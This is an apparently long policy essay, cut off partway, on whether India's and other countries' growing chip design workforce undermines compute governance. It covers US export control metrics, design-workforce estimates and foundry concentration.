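# Does the geographic spread of chip design talent weaken compute-based AI governance?

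## How an AI chip is made and what compute governance controls

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, tracking or setting conditions on the chips it needs. These chips are AI accelerators, designed to train or run AI models in data centers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Governments took up the idea because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects, and only a handful of factories can make the most advanced ones.

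Chip designers work in many more places than that. The United States, Taiwan, Israel, Britain, China and India all have design hubs, meaning countries or cities with many chip design engineers, whoever employs them. Common estimates put about a fifth of the world's chip design engineers in India alone. Whether this spread weakens compute governance depends on how much a designer can do without a factory, which depends on how a chip is made.

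### From architecture to data center

The Nvidia H100 is a convenient example because much of the writing on export controls uses it as a benchmark. It went on sale in 2022 and is no longer Nvidia's best accelerator.

Work on such a chip begins with its architecture. A team at Nvidia decides how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats they will handle, how much memory will sit near them and how fast the chip will exchange data with neighboring chips. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so most of an accelerator is a large array of units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The H100 has 528 blocks of these units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores.

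Other engineers then specify what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock, using a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language. For standard parts, such as the interface to memory, designers often license a ready-made circuit block, called an IP core, instead of writing their own.

Engineers then verify the design by simulating it and trying to make it fail. A chip company usually can't patch a mistake after release, as a software company can, because the mistake is in the silicon. A corrected version costs millions of dollars and takes months. Verification often needs more engineers than writing the description did.

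In physical layout, engineers turn the written circuit description into a geometric plan of the chip. Using electronic design automation (EDA) software, they convert the description into logic gates, place about 80 billion transistors, wire them together, and check that signals arrive on time and that no part of the chip overheats. For this they need the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a set of confidential files that define for the software what the foundry's factory can make. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export controls, notes in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that every manufacturing process has its own PDK. A finished layout therefore fits only one process at one manufacturer. Designers who lose access to that manufacturer keep their architecture and most of their circuit description, but they have to redo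 the layout for another manufacturer, if one has a good enough factory.

Tape-out is when the designer hands the finished files to the factory. The designers then mostly wait while the factory turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, and projects their patterns onto silicon wafers layer by layer, in many hundreds of steps over several months. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and is named with a number of nanometers. The number no longer gives the size of actual features on the chip, but smaller numbers still mean more advanced manufacturing.

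The finished processor die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a useful accelerator. HBM is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Other companies make it in their own factories. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares two accelerators that contain the same logic die, the H100 and the later H200. The H200 runs AI models better because it has six newer memory stacks instead of the H100's five older ones.

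Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into a working accelerator. The foundry may do this itself or leave it to an OSAT, a contractor that packages and tests chips. Server makers then mount the accelerators, often eight to a machine, and data center operators wire thousands of machines together. Most AI developers rent time on these machines from a cloud company rather than owning them.

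### Why design and manufacture separated

In the industry's first decades, a chip company normally designed and made its own chips, as Intel and Samsung still do. Two developments made it possible to separate design from manufacturing. In 1980 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published a textbook that showed how a factory could reduce its requirements to a set of rules, so that someone who had never visited it could design a working chip. Meanwhile, factories kept getting more expensive. A leading one now costs tens of billions of dollars and has to run close to full capacity to recover that cost, and few companies sell enough chips to fill one.

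TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, built its business on solving this problem. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by its customers. It pools orders from hundreds of customers, and because it sells no chips of its own, they can show it their designs without helping a competitor. Its customers are fabless companies, which design chips and pay others to make them. A fabless company needs engineers, software licenses and enough money for a tape-out. Nvidia has been fabless since its founding in 1993.

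Chip design can spread to new places more easily than manufacturing. A design is a file, and a company can open a design office wherever it finds engineers, but a foundry depends on machines, chemicals, suppliers and experienced staff that are very hard to assemble anywhere new.

### Four properties of chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. They argued that compute matters, noting that the computing power behind notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. They also argued that four properties of compute make it governable.

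Large concentrations of chips are *detectable*. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can photograph the building that houses it. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who finds a data center still does not know what runs in it.

Chips are also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of a dataset or algorithm can make another. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

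AI chips are *quantifiable*, because a regulator can count them and measure their speed. They also come from a *concentrated supply chain* with several chokepoints, which are steps run by so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to others.

The fourth property, concentration, describes the industry at a particular time, whereas detectability and excludability follow from a chip's physical characteristics. Sastry and colleagues say that concentration could change. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives only the first three properties as the rationale for compute governance and treats the concentration of manufacturing as an opportunity that is already shrinking.

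Sastry and colleagues count design among the concentrated steps in the chip supply chain, along with fabrication and the lithography machines it relies on. They had Nvidia's dominance of data center GPUs in mind. If many more companies in many more countries begin to design accelerators, data centers will still be detectable by their power use, and physical access to chips will be just as easy to restrict. Measuring computing power will get somewhat harder, since a regulator will have to assess dozens of unfamiliar chips where a few product lines used to cover most of the market. The main effect will be a less concentrated supply chain, and how much this weakens compute governance depends on whether fabrication and lithography are sufficient chokepoints without design.

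Governing the designers directly looks much less promising. Sastry and colleagues also scored the people who build AI models, rating them low on quantifiability and medium on the other three properties, while compute scored high on all four. Their reasons were that skill is hard to measure and that civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do about it, and both apply equally to chip engineers.

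### Four tools

Export controls are the oldest and most widely used of the tools that rest on these properties. Governments require companies to get a license before shipping certain chips, or the machines for making them, to certain buyers. The controls rely on excludability and work best at a chokepoint.

Tracking follows chips after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, and rules that would make cloud companies verify who their large customers are. Export controls need such measures because, as Ansari points out, they depend on someone being able to notice when a buyer in a permitted country passes chips on to a forbidden one, and the controls themselves provide no way to detect this.

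Training thresholds place duties on AI developers according to how much computation they use to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Critics object that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do and becomes rougher as algorithms improve. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and similar signals have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against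 an operator who is trying to hide.

The last tool is to build features into the chip, such as a meter that counts operations, a lock that needs a valid license, or a check on the chip's location. On-chip meters that could withstand tampering are still being researched. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. This is the only one of the four tools that the chip's designer has to implement.

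### How US law measures chips and sorts countries

An export control needs a line that a company's lawyers can check against a data sheet. The American one is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in 2023 as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication.

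*peak FLOPS*, by the engineer Glenn Lockwood, gives the figures needed to calculate the H100's TPP. Each of the chip's 528 tensor cores performs 512 multiply-and-add operations per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. That makes about 494.7 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second, so the TPP is 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,830, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

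This calculation gives double the right answer if it uses the speed listed in NVIDIA's specifications. The listed speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits assumes the chip can skip half the work because half the numbers are zeros. The legal definition doesn't count this shortcut. Using the 8-bit speed gives the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

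A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the die in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its density reaches 5.92. Without this rule, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and join them in the package. The controls exempt chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming hardware is exempt.

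Designers use these numbers as specifications. The Institute for Progress describes the H20 as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed specifically to comply with the export rules.

Export controls also depend on the destination. US rules sort countries into lettered Country Groups, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, and one country can belong to several. Group A contains members of the international export control regimes and other partners. Group D contains countries of concern, under five headings: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). China and Russia are both in D:5, but Macau is not, so the chip rules repeatedly name it separately.

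The 2023 rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6. BIS would presume approval for most of these destinations and denial for D:5 and Macau. India is not in Group D and has been in A:5 since BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018).

In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the license requirement also covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever those subsidiaries operate, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An office in Bengaluru that orders an advanced chip is therefore subject to the requirement if its parent company is headquartered in Beijing.

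The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The 2023 rule introduced total processing performance (TPP) as a measure and covered more countries. Rules of December 2024 and January 2025 covered more foreign production and required foundries to do more checks on their customers. The Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of the H200. The government tightened the controls again in November 2026. According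 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a license for chips bound for any data center that rents Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and made a foundry's options depend on where a chip's designer or its parent company is based.

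The spread of design talent could weaken compute governance in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. It could change how many advanced chips exist, if new designers get more out of the world's factories or manage without the best ones. It could change who gets the chips, if a restricted buyer can find a designer abroad to order on its behalf. And it could change what features the chips carry, because a meter or lock has to be added at the design stage, and each additional design team would have to agree to include it.

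## Where chip designers work and what they are trusted to design

India is usually said to have 20% of the world's chip design engineers, the most quoted figure for the spread of chip design. That share is roughly right, but the headcounts given with it range from 24,000 to 150,000. Knowing where engineers work also reveals little about what they get to decide. An engineer in Bengaluru may spend her days checking one block of a processor that a team in California specified and an American company owns. For compute governance, her job is very different from one at an Indian company that sends its own designs to TSMC.

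### Where the 20% figure comes from

An early version of the claim comes from Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT. When he announced a ₹76,000 crore (about $10 billion) incentive package for the chip industry in December 2021, he said that nearly 20% of engineers in the global semiconductor industry come from India, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. The figure counts engineers by origin, so it includes an Indian engineer at Intel in Oregon. It also counts both engineers who run factories and those who design chips. Vaishnaw put the number of design engineers working in India at around 24,000, according to People Matters' *India aims to expand the engineering talent pool*.

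The next year, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told India's first semiconductor conference that the country had as much as 20% of the world's semiconductor design engineers, as ITPro reported in *India lures chip firms in bid to become global semiconductor giant*. In September 2022, *Is India a 'semiconductor design' nation?* (Singal, 2022) repeated the "up to 20%" figure and added that India had more than 100,000 such engineers, but gave no method for either number.

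Western readers mostly know the figure from *Assessing India's Readiness to Assume a Greater Role* (2024), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The American and Indian chip industry associations commissioned the report, which puts India's share of the world's design engineers at about 20%, or about 125,000 people. Its footnote cites Singal's article, but the number 125,000 does not appear there. The number probably comes from an Indian talent committee's estimate for 2022, which the government cited to parliament in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Semiconductor R&D* (2024). The committee's members came from chip companies, universities and government, according to KNN India's *Semiconductor Workforce In India Expected To Reach 1.2 Million By 2032* (2023).

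*The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), by the American trade group Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimates that there were 187,000 design engineers worldwide in 2021, of whom 35,000 (18.7%) were in India. This is the only figure here with a published method. Analysts used LinkedIn profiles to count design engineers at the top chip companies and device makers, then adjusted the totals for China, India and Taiwan with government data and industry benchmarks.

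*Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) reuses this LinkedIn count in a chart that gives India 19%. Its text gives 20% and cites a trade website, with no visible count behind the figure. Readers could easily mistake the two figures for independent confirmations.

The 20% and 125,000 figures are inconsistent. If 125,000 people were a fifth of the world's chip designers, the total would be 625,000, more than three times SIA's estimate. A venture capital report that the European Commission (2025) summarized equates the same 20% with about 150,000 people, which implies a total of 750,000. Combining the 125,000 figure for India with SIA's numbers for every other country also gives an odd result, raising India's share to 45%.

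SIA's estimate of 35,000 is probably too low. ITIF reports that Texas Instruments employed more than 2,500 people in India and Synopsys, which makes design software, more than 5,500. AMD planned to add 3,000 engineers there and reach nearly 10,000 staff by 2028, so it already had about 7,000. Together, these three companies employed about 15,000 people, and almost all of the 25 largest chip design companies have centers in India. Not all of these employees design chips, and ITIF's numbers are about two years newer than SIA's, but SIA also warns that it may have undercounted.

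India's share is also too low if the undercount is worse there than elsewhere. It may be worse because India has many design-service firms, which do design work for other companies under contract, and a search of the top chip companies can easily miss their staff. "About a fifth" is a fair summary of the evidence on India's share, with a plausible headcount from 35,000 to 125,000 or more.

### How other countries compare

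SIA's count is useful because it covers every region and lists the number of engineers in each alongside the chip revenue of companies headquartered there.

| Location | Design engineers, 2021 | Share of engineers | Revenue of local chip companies, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60,000 | 32% | $258 billion |
| China | 52,000 | 28% | $41 billion |
| India | 35,000 | 19% | $0 billion |
| Everywhere else | 40,000 | 21% | $257 billion |

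India has some revenue, but it rounds to zero in billions. China's headcount is somewhat overstated because SIA included all research and development staff at Chinese fabless companies. SIA expected the Chinese design workforce to grow by 6% a year and the American one by less than 1%. If those rates have held, China's design workforce became larger than the American one around 2024.

The other 40,000 engineers work in Europe, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the rest of the world, and SIA counts no more than 11,000 in any of these five. Taiwan's importance to the chip industry therefore comes far more from its factories than from the size of its design workforce. SIA includes Israel, Malaysia and Vietnam in the "rest of the world", so by its count they have at most 11,000 design engineers between them.

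Israel, Malaysia and Vietnam differ as places to design chips. Amazon's AI accelerators come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015, so engineers in a small hub have had a large part in a product line that competes with Nvidia's. Malaysia's strength is packaging and testing, and the market research firm IDC (2024) says it is expanding from there into manufacturing and design. IDC says Vietnam competes on cost.

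### What the design centers do

In 1985, Texas Instruments became the first foreign chip company to open a research center in Bengaluru. Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and most other large designers followed, mainly to Bengaluru and later also to Hyderabad. AMD planned its newest Bengaluru campus, part of a $400 million investment, as its largest design center anywhere. Companies that make chipmaking machines also design in India. ITIF counts more than 2,000 employees at Lam Research's Indian unit, whose hardware team designs parts for all of Lam's product lines.

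These centers work on the newest process nodes. Two centers for designing 3-nanometer chips opened in Noida and Bengaluru in May 2025, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Tech Observer's *India now hosts 7% of global semiconductor design centres, says govt* reports that a minister has told parliament that Indian engineers are designing at 2 nanometers. India's first commercial chip factory, by contrast, will start at 28 nanometers.

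India's share of the world's chip design work is harder to measure than its number of designers. ITIF cites an industry estimate that 3,000 chips are designed in India each year, but a chip can count as designed in India when an Indian team did only part of the work. Varadarajan and colleagues, using a BIS survey of companies, give India 7% of the world's chip design facilities. India has 19% of the engineers in LinkedIn data, which suggests that its sites are unusually large. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of sources, and neither measures how much design work is done in India.

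Who does which part of the work matters more for governance. Circuit design, layout and verification take up most of the labor in a chip project, but most of the decisions that shape the product come earlier, in settling what the chip must do and which blocks it will contain. The briefing deck for BCG and SIA's (2022) design study puts these two stages first. A country can therefore have many designers but little say over architecture.

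Indian engineers have usually designed chips to specifications set elsewhere. In a 2025 report covered in The Tribune's *Around 20% of world's chip design engineers based in India*, Bastion Research describes American teams that define architecture and product strategy, and Indian teams that implement and verify. Shaswath TR, who runs the Chennai chip start-up Mindgrove, told ITIF that the country's designers are "great at receiving a specification and designing it" but have historically been weaker at coming up with one themselves. Satya Gupta, president of an Indian chip design society, told Singal that digital design skills in India matched those elsewhere, but that engineers needed to improve at conceiving new products and at high-end analog and radio design.

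Muthukrishnan C, who heads an accelerator for fabless start-ups, rates Indian influence higher. He told Singal that Indian engineers take part in every stage, from specification and architecture to testing the finished chip. He has an interest in promoting them, but he may well be right, since some engineers in Bengaluru can work on an architecture team even if their site doesn't make the final decisions about the architecture.

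Most of the 2026 evidence that India now handles whole projects comes from people with a stake in the claim. When Qualcomm unveiled a 2-nanometer wafer in February, Vaishnaw said that Indian engineers had moved past back-office work and now designed products end to end (Business Today, *How India Is Becoming A Global Semiconductor Design Hub*, 2026). The article's example is silicon validation, the last stage of a project, in which engineers test the manufactured chip. This example doesn't show who decided what the chip should be.

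NITI Aayog's *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government's own think tank, gives a more cautious account. Published three months after Vaishnaw's remarks, it lists expertise in design and system architecture among the things India should build by 2035. Its contributors include the president of Intel India and the head of AMD's Bengaluru site, who know what their centers do. Most likely, Indian sites increasingly take a chip all the way from specification to working silicon, but the specification still usually comes from a head office abroad.

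Companies decide whether a chip will have hardware safeguards, such as a usage meter or a location check, when they define the product and its architecture. As long as a few companies make these decisions at their head offices, a government can negotiate with those companies, even if the engineers who implement the safeguards work in a dozen countries.

### Who owns the designs

Ownership of chip design has spread much less than employment. Varadarajan and colleagues find that companies headquartered in the United States hold 51% of the chip design market. In logic chips, the category that includes processors and AI accelerators, the American share of value added is 65%.

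These companies rely heavily on engineers abroad. SIA counted 94,000 chip designers working for them, half of the world's total. About 40% of those, or roughly 38,000, worked outside the United States, which is more than SIA found in all of India. SIA adds that most American companies keep what it calls the "core nexus for design innovation" at home. It was arguing for American subsidies and had reason to stress the home sites, but its claim is consistent with what Indian founders say about specifications.

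ITIF finds that most chip design work in India serves foreign multinationals and has not yet produced a large local industry. Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, complained to Outlook Business that India rarely uses its design strength to build its own products.

By SIA's count, China has about 50% more chip designers than India, and its ownership pattern is very different. Varadarajan and colleagues put the number of Chinese fabless companies at more than 3,000. The 25 largest doubled their combined revenue from $12.2 billion in 2017 to $24.4 billion in 2020. Chinese investors also put money into dozens of young AI chip companies, which raised $4.5 billion in 2021 alone.

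For export controls, who owns a chip design matters more than the number of engineers, because the owner places the order at the foundry. When engineers in Bengaluru lay out a chip for AMD, AMD has it made, sells it, and has to answer to the US government for where it goes. Thousands more such engineers would not create a new seller of accelerators, but one well-funded Indian company with its own architecture would.

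Ownership of the leading chip companies can shift between countries within a generation. Six of the ten largest chip companies by revenue were Japanese in 1990 and none were in 2020, according to SIA's ranking, which leaves out foundries. But a large pool of designers does not by itself create locally owned chip companies. In February 2023, nearly four decades after Texas Instruments arrived in Bengaluru, ITIF estimated that there were only 21 Indian start-ups in chip design and manufacturing combined.

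### Why the work keeps moving

Cost is the obvious reason. Americans who worked in chip design earned about $170,000 on average in 2020, three times the US median, and salaries in India are far lower. Designing a chip has also become much more expensive, which gives companies a strong reason to look for cheaper engineers. SIA's figures, which include software, verification and prototypes, rise from $29 million for a chip on the best process of 2006 to $542 million for one on the best process of 2020.

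The United States may not find enough chip designers at home. SIA estimated that American universities would graduate about 156,000 students a year in fields that could lead to chip design, but that only about 2% would enter it. That would add some 3,300 designers a year, while about 2,650 would leave through retirement, emigration or a change of career. SIA forecast that by 2030 the country would have 66,000 designers and need 89,000 to keep its market share. The forecast also supported SIA's case for subsidies, and the 89,000 figure assumes that the American share should stay the same. For these reasons, the low number of new designers is stronger evidence of a shortage than the projected gap.

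India produces more than 800,000 engineering graduates a year, though ITIF notes that only a small fraction are ready for industry work when they finish. The Indian talent committee expected the country to need another 275,000 people in chip design within a decade, more than double its estimate of the existing workforce. A government that tried to keep chip design in one country despite these pressures would have to restrict hiring, office openings and engineers' access to technology.

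### What Indian companies have made for themselves

India set up its Design Linked Incentive scheme in December 2021 to help local companies own chip designs as well as work on other companies' designs. Start-ups get remote access to design software and a library of licensed circuit blocks, according to the Press Information Bureau. The scheme also subsidizes testing finished chips and making prototypes, which share a wafer with other customers' designs to cut costs.

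Start-ups in the program had completed 16 tape-outs by early 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Scale Chip Design Base, Targets 50 Fabless Firms*. Six of these had led to chips on relatively advanced nodes such as 12 nanometers. Tech Observer reports a slightly different official figure of seven fabricated chips, some of which TSMC made on its 12-nanometer process. Designing for that process is serious engineering, since Nvidia used a 12-nanometer TSMC process for its V100 accelerator in 2017, but the process is several generations behind those used for current accelerators.

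Universities completed another 122 tape-outs, and a government laboratory in Mohali made 56 of their chips. These university projects are mostly useful as training. About 67,000 students and 1,000 start-up engineers had used the program's design software for a total of 22.5 million hours. That averages about 330 hours each, or two months of full-time work. Vaishnaw has said that India produced 67,000 semiconductor-trained engineers in four years, apparently counting these same students. Two months with the software is a good start for a student, but it is not comparable to years on a commercial chip team.

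Money has been the tighter limit. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in July 2026 that a company could get only about ₹15 crore (roughly $1.6 million) under the incentive scheme, while a high-end chip needs ₹1,000 crore or more (The Pioneer, *Semicon 2.0 equity incentives to boost AI chip investment*, 2026). The ministry told parliament in 2024 that the entire scheme had a budget of ₹1,000 crore, so India had planned to support a whole fabless industry with the cost of one advanced chip. SIA's estimate of the cost of designing a 5-nanometer chip is about five times higher.

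Private investors have not filled the gap. A chip start-up may need eight to ten years of steady funding before it earns a return, and Indian venture capital is small compared with American or Chinese funds. Start-ups also have to send their designs abroad for prototyping.

Semicon 2.0, the successor program that the government approved on July 15, 2026, is meant to change this. It has about $14 billion over six years for the whole chip industry and gives priority to chips that Indian companies design. The state will put money in alongside approved venture capital funds, through grants, equity or a share of royalties. Krishnan said the government lacks the capacity to pick winners and would leave that to the investors. He set no upper limit on support for an advanced chip.

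Official claims already overstate the program's results. On September 17, 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Govt To Target 200 Chip Design Startups, Companies Under Semicon 2.0* (2026) reported 200 design companies as a target. Two days later, IANS's *200 chip design companies emerge under India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026) reported the minister as saying that at least 200 had already emerged. The target is more believable, since Krishnan had counted 105 start-ups in July and the government had published the scheme's rules only at the end of August.

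None of the Indian-owned chips that ITIF describes is an AI accelerator for data centers. Mindgrove designs 28-nanometer chips for meters, appliances and other connected devices, while Saankhya Labs and Signalchip make wireless chips. As of July 2026, Krishnan still described designing India's own advanced chips as a goal for Semicon 2.0. The government defines advanced chips as 7 nanometers or smaller, and he did not expect India to be able to manufacture them in that time. An Indian company that designs a competitive accelerator before the early 2030s will therefore need a foreign foundry to make it.

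## Why designers without factories cannot produce compute

An Indian start-up with a first-rate accelerator design still needs wafers from a foundry, memory from one of three manufacturers and a packaging line. Few companies can supply any of these, and another 100,000 designers in Bengaluru would not increase that number. This is the main reason to think the spread of design talent matters little for compute governance, though it is a stronger argument about how many chips exist than about who ends up with them.

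### How few companies each step depends on

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score. American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

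Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry, using 2025 market shares for the chipmaking steps. The last column below is 10,000 divided by the index score.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
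| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the whole HBM market, and shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce exactly this score. Cloud computing scores only 1,410. The Dutch company ASML makes all extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer.

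The packaging score depends on how the market is defined. It covers CoWoS, TSMC's own method of mounting processor and memory dies side by side, so a high TSMC share is expected. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, but the score is still a fair description for now. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could verify AI agreements, finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield.

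All these scores measure concentration among companies, not where engineers work. Akimitsu also reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. That share alone adds about 7,400 to the index, and it would still do so if the company moved all its designers to Hyderabad. Applying the formula to countries' shares of design engineers, using SIA's headcount, gives only about 2,200. AI models show the opposite pattern. Akimitsu's index is about 500 for the organizations that develop leading models, but it exceeds 5,000 when he groups them by country, because most are American or Chinese.

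If design talent spreads and new accelerator companies grow out of it, the 86% share will fall, but the packaging and lithography scores will not. Sastry and colleagues counted design among the concentrated steps in 2024, but two more recent works on restraining AI rely only on concentration in other steps. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) names factories, HBM and EUV machines as the steps that make it practical to track new chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* adds packaging.

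### What a better design is worth

A simple model shows how much a designer can change:

total compute = wafers × good dies per wafer × performance per die

Suppose a foundry supplies 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work, for a total of 420,000 good dies. If a better team designs a chip that is 20% faster on the same process, its 420,000 dies do the work of 504,000 of the old ones. If no foundry takes the order, neither design produces any chips.

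These numbers are illustrative but plausible. About 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a standard wafer. According to *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026), TSMC's 3-nanometer output reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026, so 10,000 wafers would be less than two days' production.

Design skill mostly affects performance per die, but it can also raise the number of usable dies. The H100's die has 576 tensor cores, and Nvidia sells it with 528 switched on, so that a die with a few faulty cores is still usable. Designers can also split a large die in two. If defects fall at random and a full-size die has a 70% chance of having none, a half-size die has a chance of √0.7, or about 84%. The 10,000 wafers then yield about 1,004,000 working halves, enough for 502,000 complete processors instead of 420,000. The real gain would be smaller, because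 communication between the halves uses some silicon and power.

Design skill cannot produce wafers, and a buyer cannot make up for missing wafers by spending more on other inputs. Akimitsu explains why lacking an input matters more than its price. When an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the finished product rises by 1% times that input's share of the total cost. Gallium makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price barely changes that cost, but a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it.

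The model overstates what designers can contribute, because it counts every good die as a finished accelerator. If the packaging lines can handle only 300,000 of the 420,000 dies, the other 120,000 go into storage, and a design with a better yield only adds to the stock. A faster design still helps, since 300,000 faster dies do more work. Packaging was the tighter limit in mid-2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

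Design matters a great deal to companies that already have wafers. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박's (2026) report on the company's October earnings call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. At that rate, a 20% better design adds as much compute as two to four years of factory expansion. Engineers in Bengaluru who improve AMD's next accelerator therefore increase the world's supply of compute.

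A new chip company mostly changes who has compute. When the foundry is full, every wafer the company gets is one that another customer does not get. The world's total compute therefore rises only if the new chip is better than the one it displaces, and falls if it is worse.

### Paying for a design and getting it made

SIA estimates that designing a chip for the most advanced process of 2020 cost $542 million, and the figure is probably higher for newer processes. That comes to about $1,300 per chip if the company makes 420,000 chips, but $54,000 per chip if it makes 10,000, before it has paid for any wafers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. A company that expects to sell 10,000 accelerators would do much better to buy Nvidia's.

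Designers with a large market of their own have an advantage. Amazon and Google can put their accelerators in their own data centers, which probably helps explain why they have competed with Nvidia while many start-ups have struggled to. India's large pool of engineers makes design work cheaper but does not provide customers for the chips.

A company that can pay for a design still needs factory capacity. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said capacity was tight but that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Five months later, supply chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) described a very uneven distribution, in which Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, while Amazon's Annapurna Labs had received more 3-nanometer capacity after increasing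 its tape-outs.

Both accounts can be true, because TSMC starts planning capacity years before it produces the wafers. Wei said in July that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. TSMC asks its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them for their plans, then lowers the forecasts because their total is higher than it believes. In Wei's words, "All the truth together is not a truth." TSMC also works out with customers how to divide wafers between accelerators and the ordinary processors that data centers need. A customer that has placed large orders for ten years has a more believable forecast than a start-up, even if nobody at TSMC favors particular customers.

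Newcomers do get manufacturing capacity. When an analyst asked about TSMC's dependence on a few large customers, Wei answered that the AI industry had many new players, some growing very fast. But the shortage is likely to last, because TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

The shortage probably makes export controls easier to enforce. A foundry with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning away a suspicious customer, because another customer will buy the wafers. In a slump, the same refusal would leave machines idle. Governments have relied most on TSMC's cooperation during a boom, and they shouldn't assume that its incentive to cooperate will always be this strong.

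### When the argument fails

A designer could get around TSMC if there were a second source of advanced wafers, and the shortage encourages one. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reports that unmet demand is moving to other foundries and to packaging and testing companies. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that several American companies were in talks with its rivals.

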